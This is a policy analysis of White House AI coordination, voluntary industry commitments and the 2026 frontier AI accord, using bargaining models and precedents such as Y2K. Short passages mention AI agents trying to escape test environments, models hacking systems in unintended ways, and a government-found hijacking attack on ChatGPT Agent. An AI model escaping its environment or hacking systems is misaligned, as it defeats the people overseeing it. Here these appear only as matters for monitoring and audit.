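Congress can also cut off funding for coordinators' posts. In April 2011, after a budget dispute that nearly shut down the government, House Republicans won a provision in the annual spending law that banned paying for four Obama posts, which critics called czars. The posts were the White House directors of health reform and urban affairs, the assistant to the president for energy and climate change, and the Treasury adviser assigned to the car task force, who also advised on manufacturing. Carol Browner had held the climate job when she negotiated the 2009 emissions deal, and Ron Bloom had taken over the car work from Rattner.

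Obama signed the law but objected to the ban in a written statement. He argued that the Constitution entitles a president to advice from White House aides, and that Congress violates the separation of powers if it seriously interferes with that advice. His administration would therefore read the provision "not to abrogate these Presidential prerogatives". Republicans accused him of going back on the deal.

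Nobody took the dispute to court, because the ban had little practical effect. Browner had already left, the health director had become a deputy chief of staff, and Bloom had moved to another White House post. A president can usually get around a ban on a job title by changing the title. Obama's constitutional argument covers only advice, so it would be much weaker if Congress refused to pay for a coordinator who made binding decisions.

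Clayton's salary is safer than Browner's was, since Congress would have to cut the pay of the director of national intelligence to stop it. His task force is more exposed. For years, Congress's spending laws have barred agencies from jointly financing an interagency group without specific approval in a statute. The FTC, the Pentagon and Clayton's office would need that approval to pool money for a permanent staff.

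## Voluntary agreements and the threat of regulation behind them

A coordinator who cannot give orders and has little money to withhold can still ask companies for promises. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each made promises to the White House twice, under Joe Biden in 2023 and under Donald Trump in September 2026. Whether a promise changes what a company does depends largely on what the company expected to happen if it refused. Economists have a simple model of the choice between agreeing and refusing.

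### What a company will accept to avoid a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled why a firm would cut pollution when no law requires it. A firm that refuses a voluntary measure risks having legislators pass a mandate. If the chance of a mandate is p, refusing costs the firm, on average, p times the cost of complying. The firm therefore accepts any voluntary measure that costs no more than that.

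To get a number out of this rule, suppose that safety effort costs a developer a constant, k, times the square of the effort, so that twice the effort costs four times as much. That is plausible for AI, since running a few more tests is cheap and holding back a finished model for months is not. Let m be the effort that a law would demand and a the effort in the agreement. If k is the same for both, the developer accepts when

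k × a² ≤ p × k × m²

The k cancels, and taking square roots gives a ≤ √p × m. The developer therefore accepts at most half of the mandated effort when p is 0.25, and at most a fifth when p is 0.04.

| Chance of a mandate (p) | Most the company will accept, as a share of mandated effort | Average effort if nobody makes an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 4% |
| 16% | 40% | 16% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
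| 64% | 80% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows why a government might want an agreement. If p is 25 percent and officials wait, the mandate arrives one time in four, so average effort is a quarter of what the law would require. A skilled negotiator could get up to half. But if the agreement prevents the mandate and the company commits to less than a quarter, the public would have been better off waiting. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could leave the environment better or worse off, depending on the strength of the threat and which side had the bargaining power.

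Developers also make some safety effort for their own reasons, and an agreement should get no credit for that. Suppose a company would make 60 percent of the mandated effort anyway, and only effort beyond that level costs it anything. The square root of p then applies only to the remaining 40 percent. With p at 0.04, the company would sign for up to 68 percent of the mandated effort, but only 8 percentage points of that would be due to steering.

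A coordinator can raise the company's limit in several ways. Doubling p, the probability of a mandate, raises the limit by only 41 percent, while doubling m, the effort the mandate would require, doubles it. The coordinator can also make the voluntary route cheaper than the law would be, for example by letting companies choose their own methods. If that halved the cost of any given effort, a company facing a 25 percent chance of a mandate would accept 71 percent of the mandated effort instead of 50 percent. In the 2009 car deal, Carol Browner had the advantage of a nearly certain mandate and targets that varied by type of vehicle.

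The company also has to believe that signing will reduce the threat. If it expects p to fall only from 25 percent to 16 percent after signing, the most effort it will agree to drops from half of the mandated level to about a third. A president can offer a fairly good guarantee because he can veto bills, but his coordinator can only pass that offer on. Neither can bind a state legislature or the next president.

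When several companies are involved, one can refuse to sign and rely on the others' signatures to prevent legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2008) extended the model to a whole industry and found that it may still be worthwhile for some firms to meet a collective target while others free-ride. The participating firms then bear a heavier burden.

### What a company will do if its rivals do it too

A developer might also hold back for reasons other than fear of regulation. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both raised the idea of a slowdown, and a company might want one but fear that its rivals would use the time to overtake it. This can be modeled as a simple game in which each company either restrains itself or races, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the company that is choosing.

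| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

Racing is worth 3 to each company whatever its rival does, while restraint is worth 4 if the rival also restrains itself and 0 if it doesn't. If a company believes its rival will restrain itself with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average, which is more than 3 only when q is above 0.75. A company that is 70 percent sure its rival will restrain itself will therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

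The confidence a company needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. Six companies signed the September accord, so each has five rivals. If one racer is enough to spoil the outcome and the companies decide independently, each has to be about 94 percent sure of every other to be about 75 percent sure that none will race (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.75).

A coordinator without statutory power could do a lot of good in this game, because each company wants restraint as long as the others go along, so no fines are needed. The coordinator can bring the companies together, get them to commit on the same day and arrange for someone they all trust to check. If those steps raise q from 0.6 to 0.8 between two rivals, restraint becomes the better choice, as its expected payoff rises from 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 3 for the alternative.

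Now suppose two numbers change. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, because the racer takes the market, and mutual racing is worth 1, because everyone spends heavily and takes more risks.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

Racing now scores exactly 1 more than restraint in each column. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, racing averages 1 + 4q and restraint averages 4q, so the company races whatever it believes about its rival. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does best by overtaking it. Both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

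Meetings and assurances cannot fix this version. The coordinator would have to change the payoffs, for example by making racers lose more than 1 through a fine or a lost license, and that takes an agency or a statute. Repetition can help a little. Suppose the companies face the same choice every few months, and each races from then on if it catches the other racing. A company that breaks away earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. This is worthwhile only if the company gives the next round less than a quarter of the weight it gives the present one. If cheating takes two rounds to detect, the threshold rises to a half. Good auditors would therefore make restraint easier to sustain even here, provided rivals learn what they find.

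It is hard to say which table describes the industry. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Trump said the AI race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". Companies that think the same way about each other are in the second game. But the article also reports that OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, without waiting for anyone else. In that case, at least, holding back alone must have been worth more to OpenAI than the zero in both tables, perhaps because it feared an accident.

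Antitrust law is another obstacle to either version, since competitors who agree to delay products risk a lawsuit. Clayton cannot exempt them. The Justice Department can say in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that states can authorize AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has accepted such arrangements since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), as long as the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it. A governor may therefore have more to offer the companies on antitrust than the White House coordinator does.

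### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reports. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed a year after the first group, according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge*.

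The companies made eight promises. They would test models for dangerous behavior before release, with help from outside experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study social risks such as bias, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

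The White House had little to threaten the companies with. Biden's staff were working on what became the October executive order, but Congress was not close to passing an AI safety bill. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies facing such a weak threat would promise little beyond what they were already doing. The newsletter item *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted at the time that the companies may already have been following most of the list. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and Google had said in May that it would build watermarks into its image models.

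Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing. The commitments had included setting up or joining such a forum, and the timing suggests that the White House affected at least the date. But a forum is easy to set up, and creating this one did not oblige any company to change a model.

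The promise to mark AI-generated content covered sound and images but not text, where marking could drive users away. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working method for watermarking ChatGPT's text but had not released it, partly because nearly a third of the users it surveyed said they would use the product less if it were watermarked. Because the promise didn't cover text, OpenAI did not break it by withholding the tool.

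In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

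These scores measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without publishing how. Security teams have good reasons to keep details private, so the 17 percent probably understates what the companies do. Some of the promises also fit poorly for signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not training frontier models. More important for judging the White House, Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before July 2023, so even OpenAI's 83 percent does not show how much the pledge changed.

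The commitments included no mechanism for checking compliance. When Biden announced them, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Each company knew its rivals had signed but had little way to learn whether they had complied.

The companies had said the promises would last until regulations covering much the same ground took effect, so Biden's departure did not formally end them. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would still keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, although each had published its own safety policy by then. A company that meant to keep its promises had no particular reason to say so to a new president who disliked Biden's AI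 policy.

### Copyright alerts, 2011 to 2017

A scheme against online piracy lasted longer, and a White House coordinator was involved in it. In July 2011, film and music companies agreed on a system of warnings with five of the largest internet providers (AT&T, Cablevision, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon). When a copyright owner spotted a subscriber sharing a film illegally, the provider would send them an alert. After as many as six alerts, the provider could temporarily slow the connection or send the subscriber to a page about copyright. The agreement did not require providers to cut anyone off.

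The coordinator was Victoria Espinel, whom newspapers called the copyright czar. Congress had created her post, the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, in 2008, and the Senate had confirmed her. But the law that created it barred her from directing law enforcement agencies and gave her no power over internet providers. In October 2011, Wired reported, based on emails released under the Freedom of Information Act, that her office had been in touch with the companies during their talks and had encouraged them. She publicly welcomed the result.

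Espinel's part was probably modest. The record companies' trade association had announced in December 2008, a year before she took office, that it would stop suing thousands of individual file sharers and work with internet providers instead. The providers also had their own reasons to cooperate. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a provider keeps its protection from copyright suits only if it has a policy for dealing with repeat offenders. Comcast, the largest provider in the group, had just bought control of NBCUniversal, which owned a film studio.

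The scheme also offers an unusual chance to see what happens to a voluntary agreement when p falls. While the companies were signing, Congress was considering tough bills against piracy websites. The bills collapsed in January 2012 after a huge online protest. If those bills had been the main threat, the providers could have walked away, yet they launched the alerts in February 2013. They may have gone ahead because the scheme was cheap, or because they still risked lawsuits, which the protest did not reduce. When companies fear lawsuits as well as legislation, p does not depend only on Congress.

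The scheme sent about 1.3 million alerts in its first ten months, and fewer than 3 percent reached the final stage. Nobody showed convincingly that it reduced piracy. Its backers closed it in January 2017, and the film studios' senior lawyer said it was not equipped to deal with the most persistent offenders. By then the copyright owners had found lawsuits a stronger tool. Cox, an internet provider outside the scheme, lost a $25 million jury verdict to the music company BMG in December 2015. An appeals court later ordered a new trial but agreed that Cox had forfeited its legal protection by failing to enforce its own policy on repeat offenders.

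### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Andrew King and Michael Lenox had better data for testing self-regulation, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), they studied Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the chemical industry's main trade association adopted after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The association required every member to sign up, but for years it did not use outside inspectors or expel members that fell short.

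King and Lenox compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each release by toxicity and adjusting for plant size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members did not clean up faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry code without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the good reputation of membership without spending the money to earn it.

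Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that plants owned by Responsible Care members released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted for toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program. An AI accord could in principle do similar harm if customers and legislators relaxed their scrutiny because companies had signed.

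Other voluntary programs appear more successful. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by the end of 1992 and by half by 1995. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that participating companies cut their releases significantly, and that companies with more to lose from coming Clean Air Act rules were more likely to take part, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. But Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that in several industries the gains disappeared after she excluded two chemicals that the law was already phasing out. Part of the program's apparent success therefore came from regulation that was already certain.

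These studies are about pollution, which factories have to measure and report every year. Frontier developers have no comparable public measure of how safe their models are, so a coordinator would have more trouble telling that an AI accord was failing than King and Lenox had with the chemical industry's code.

### The September 2026 accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, according to Semafor and Politico reports relayed by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch with AI executives on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests, and according to Politico's sources he and administration officials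 helped shape the text.

Clayton became AI czar five days after the signing, so no coordinator negotiated the accord. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the side with more bargaining power gets the better end of the range, and a company that writes the first draft has a good chance of getting terms close to the least the government will accept. Trump had also given up his main bargaining chip, the threat of a mandate. Earlier that day he promised that the government would not limit AI development and said he would "never stifle" it, so companies didn't need to sign anything to avoid a mandate.

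The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All the companies except xAI had signed Biden's commitments in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon had also signed in 2023 but did not sign the new document.

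The companies promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits". In the first, a company monitors what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists a run of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that preceded this promise. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. The fourth is a committee of independent directors, who receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the fixes.

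The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord contains no penalty, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not name the FTC, whose chairman he appointed to the task force's leadership within the week.

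The design resembles the one Congress imposed on public companies' accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers maintain controls over the books, outside auditors test them, and independent directors hire the auditors and hear their findings. Clayton worked with those rules for years at the SEC. The law also provides for a federal board that inspects the auditors, public reports, and prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The companies in the AI accord have adopted the layers of oversight without a federal inspector, public reports or criminal penalties.

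The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he has the final say over who sits on its board.

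Private audit reports are a particular weakness in the game between rivals. If OpenAI's auditor reports only to OpenAI's directors, Google learns nothing about whether OpenAI is holding back, and Google's q does not change. No company promised to delay a model or stop training one, so a company could carry out all four layers in good faith and still race.

Observers disagreed about what the signing meant. Amodei said it was only a start, while David Sacks, the former AI czar, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Rugaber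 and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised to do, some of what they agreed to.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no timetable until the task force and the six companies met on 3 December. Semafor's Ashley Gold reported the dates that day, and the White House published them on one of its X accounts that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Clayton's three vice chairs, Michael, Kupor and Ferguson, attended the meeting, as did Michael Kratsios.

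| Layer | Agreed step | Date | What the companies can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | How fast to go after that |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | What counts as the minimum |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
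| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what to show them and when they finish |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting takes place at all |

The companies committed to having the standards in place, but they agreed only that they "will aim to" hold a board meeting, in the White House's words as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, so missing the date for that meeting would not break a promise. The promises remain voluntary, and nobody set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The first audit could therefore arrive long after the release of the models it was supposed to check.

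Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That is fair in one respect, because in September an outsider could not have shown that a company was late, whereas after 31 December anyone can ask for the auditor's name. A shared deadline also does some of a convener's work in the first game between rivals, since each company can see whether the other five have hired an auditor.

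Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor from scratch. A developer has to choose a firm with the right skills, agree on which staff and systems the auditor may see, and settle who owns the findings. Companies that accepted the 31 December date were probably well into those talks already or planning a very light first contract. SpaceX is the most interesting signatory to watch because xAI, unlike the other five, had not signed the 2023 promises about outside testing.

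The companies could give the accord some legal force without federal action. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and can face a civil penalty for not following it. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire one. If Meta promised in its California framework to complete an outside audit by a set date and missed the deadline, the state's attorney general could sue. A coordinator who wanted the promises to last could ask all six companies to put such commitments in their frameworks, and would learn something from any refusal. The request would be awkward, given Trump's effort to strike down such state laws.

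### How likely a mandate has become since the midterms

Some direct evidence shows that fear of regulation influences the developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May, people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with a new White House effort on powerful models, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". These sources were unnamed and had an interest in appearing cooperative. The effort ended in June with Trump's order on voluntary early access to new models, in which he asked for a shorter review than first planned, so the companies benefited from cooperating in this instance.

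At the end of September, p, the probability of legislation, looked low. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said that the solutions in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because the technology had changed, and he called consensus "elusive". Zuckerberg first discussed the accord with Johnson, so it is reasonable to suspect that some members of Congress saw it as a substitute for a bill.

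The congressional elections of 3 November probably raised p somewhat. A month after the vote, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, and not only the states, must act decisively. Incidents at several developers have kept the subject in the news, and some of the industry now wants a statute. Anthropic has proposed its own bill. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

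Any figure for p, the probability of a mandate, is a judgment, but splitting it into parts makes it easier to dispute. The mandate here means a federal law with binding safety duties for frontier developers, passed before Trump leaves office. Before the elections, a reasonable guess was a 25 percent chance that both houses would pass such a bill and a 40 percent chance that Trump would then sign it, for a combined 10 percent. The second figure is that high because Congress would probably attach something he wants, such as an override of state AI laws. After the elections, 35 percent and 45 percent seem fair, which gives about 16 percent.

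In Segerson and Miceli's model, that increase raises the most a developer would accept from 32 to 40 percent of the mandated effort, counting only effort beyond what it would do anyway. Because this limit depends on the square root of the probability of a law, an error in estimating the probability changes the limit less than proportionally. If the true probability is 8 percent, the limit is 28 percent. By the same reckoning, if signing makes a law much less likely, an agreement that gets less than 16 percent of the mandated effort from a developer is worse than waiting for Congress.

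The elections may also have lowered m, since narrow bills are often easier to pass than broad ones. Anthropic's draft would take effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A developer has less to fear from such a law, at least for its everyday safety work, than from one that required audits of every frontier model. If p rose from 10 to 16 percent while the expected mandate became a quarter less demanding, the most that companies would accept would drop slightly, from 32 to 30 percent of the original mandate.

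State law is less speculative because SB 53 already binds the largest developers, so p is 1 for the duties it contains. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Strict regulation by California would give Clayton more leverage even if Congress did nothing, as it did for Browner in 2009.

The accord could also weaken the threat that gives it force. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns that treating voluntary measures as a permanent answer could lead to a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. Legislators who see six companies hire auditors on time in December may decide they have more urgent bills to pass. The companies know this, which gives them a reason to meet the first deadlines, when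 doing so costs little. The more expensive steps come later, once auditors have found problems and fixing them would delay a release. If the threat of regulation has weakened by then, a developer has less reason to take those steps.

Clayton can counter this by asking Trump to keep open the possibility of a law. The task force's February report is a natural time to do so, since the task force should know by then which companies kept their word. If Clayton recommended writing the four layers into law and Trump did not object, p would rise by more than it probably did on election day.

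## Staff, technical expertise and access to information

The task force's February report should be able to name the companies that hired an auditor on time. Judging whether any company's models have become safer will be much harder, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence and the government employs few people who could interpret it.

### What a coordinator would need to know

To change how a developer behaves, a coordinator needs to know what the developer's models can do, what the developer has already tested and whether the controls it promised work. Without that knowledge, a coordinator may ask for something useless or accept a promise to do what the developer has already done.

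Developers often use their strongest models internally before outsiders can try them. Even after release, ordinary questioning reveals little about what a model can do. If it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could answer without them. To find that out, testers need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

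Checking a control takes even more access. Suppose a company says that its monitoring system catches AI agents that try to leave their test environment, and an outsider watches it catch 100 attempts out of 100. A system that missed 3 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the outsider would need to see the system catch about 30,000 attempts without a miss. Only the company has that many, and if it chooses easy ones, the result is little evidence that the system catches harder ones.

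| Question | Where the evidence is | Who in government can see it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model, including versions without safeguards | Government testers, if the developer gives them access |
| What has the company tested? | Internal test records | The FTC, if it demands them for an investigation |
| Does a promised control work? | Logs of how staff and customers use the model | No agency routinely |
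| What has gone wrong? | The same logs, and the staff who investigated | California for the gravest incidents; otherwise whomever the company tells |

### Koskinen and the Year 2000 problem

John Koskinen had a similar problem in 1998, with far more companies. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate payments or stop working. No White House official could inspect the software of every bank, utility and hospital.

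Bill Clinton brought back Koskinen, a former deputy director for management at OMB, as an assistant to the president. He started on 9 March 1998 and first met his full council on 16 April, according to Washington Technology (1998). By May he had met the heads of 41 agencies. Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998) describes a council with one senior representative from each department, reporting directly to Clinton.

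Koskinen had only a handful of staff and relied on the agencies, each of which already knew the industries it dealt with. In a May interview for Government Executive's *Koskinen* (1998), he listed working groups on energy, telecommunications, finance, emergency preparedness and the workforce. By August he had organized 34, covering industries from electricity to health care, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen vs. Y2K* (1998).

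The groups gathered information through organizations that companies already trusted. For electricity, the Energy Department asked the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's reliability body, to track the utilities' progress. The council surveyed the utilities, published the results and ran national drills in 1999. Companies supplied most of the information, so a utility that exaggerated its progress could have misled the council and the government.

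Banking was different because examiners could inspect banks' records without permission, and regulators formally ordered some slow banks to fix their systems. Koskinen had no such power, but he could draw on what the examiners learned. GAO, Congress's auditor, also pushed him to rely less on agencies' own assurances. It recommended that he name a lead agency for each priority, responsible for testing systems end to end and getting independent checks, and later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

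Many companies' lawyers had advised them to say little, because admitting that their software was faulty could give evidence to someone who later sued, and they could also be sued for wrongly declaring it fixed. In July 1998 Clinton proposed a law to ease these fears, and he signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on 19 October.

The act did four things:

- It stopped plaintiffs from using a company's labeled readiness disclosure in court to prove that what it said was true.
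- It protected companies from suits over inaccurate statements unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that the company knew a statement was wrong, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy.
- It gave competitors an antitrust exemption for sharing information about the problem and its solutions.
- It let agencies collect data under a promise not to release it or use it against the company in a civil suit.

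Congress left companies liable for failures that harmed someone. It also excluded from the act's protection statements in SEC filings and most statements companies made to consumers when selling to them. By December, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said it had helped industry groups share information. Nobody can say how much of this sharing the act caused, since the approaching deadline also gave companies a reason to talk.

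The government set up an Information Coordination Center for the Y2K date change, at a reported cost of about $50 million. The center worked around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, and the council closed that spring after checking for trouble on 29 February (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000). In one of the most serious American failures, the Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process images from some of its spy satellites.

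American companies and governments, not Koskinen's staff, fixed the country's software, and the Commerce Department estimated that they spent about $100 billion on the problem. Banks and utilities had strong reasons to pay for the work themselves, since their customers would have left or sued if the systems failed. Many large companies had started before Koskinen was appointed.

His most plausible contribution was to spread information, especially to organizations that had started late, and to give the public a reliable forecast. In November 1999 he told the House that power, telephone, financial and transport networks would keep working, though "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Text* (1999). The forecast was accurate, which was useful in itself because people who expected chaos might have emptied their bank accounts. Those involved gave more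 generous accounts. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between countries, called its own effort "uniquely successful".

An AI coordinator has a harder job than Koskinen did. An engineer could test a payroll system by setting its clock forward to 2000, but there is no equally decisive test for whether an AI agent will misbehave. Companies also gained nothing from leaving the date problem unfixed, and banks wanted their rivals to fix their systems because they all exchanged payments. An AI developer that spends three extra months on safety tests, however, may lose customers to one that doesn't. The 1998 act is still a useful model for sharing information, though only Congress could offer AI developers protection as broad as companies had in Koskinen's time.

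### Who works for the task force

Clayton's task force has no known permanent staff. The leaders listed in the Associated Press account of its launch, published in Fortune, all run something else full time. Clayton's AI portfolio covers broad technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, and he handles it alongside his intelligence post. He therefore has less time for AI than Koskinen had for the Year 2000 date problem, which was Koskinen's whole job.

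Agencies can lend employees to the White House, which has to reimburse their salaries only after 180 days in a fiscal year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by two more. These arrangements could give Clayton a small technical team quickly, though the lending agency still decides its employees' promotions and can recall them. Scott Kupor could help through the civil service. His office launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two-year terms, with technology companies as partners.

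### The government's testing center

The government's main specialists in testing AI models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center cannot require anyone to hand over a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their major new models before and after release.

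With that access, a small team can find problems a developer has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were harmless, but the testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and took control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

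This counts as steering because OpenAI would not have made the fix when it did without the government's testers. It was an easy case, since OpenAI wanted a secure product and the repair was quick. The account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing responsive. Nobody has shown that CAISI persuaded a developer to delay a model or give up a profitable feature.

By November 2026 CAISI was in poor shape, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 77 minutes or so, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI has had a few dozen staff at most, and some have left. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the center's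 parent institute, is now also its acting director.

The center has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Clayton may still see the unpublished findings, but a developer has less reason to fix a problem if its customers will never hear of it. CAISI has no power to punish developers, so publicity is the only pressure it can apply.

CAISI's position within the government is changing too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited The Information as saying that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

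ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials closer to the president could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. Clayton gains less from the move than it might seem, because the three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross instead of him, although he and Cairncross run the accord working group together.

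Congress could strengthen CAISI by writing it into law and authorizing its funding. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though a committee vote is an early step toward passage.

Some of the technical work has gone to agencies outside the White House. Trump's June order on early access to new models told the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer can ask in advance whether a model it is building is likely to qualify. The order (Federal Register, 2026) is mainly about protecting computer systems from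 attack, so the benchmark probably measures hacking ability better than it measures other dangers.

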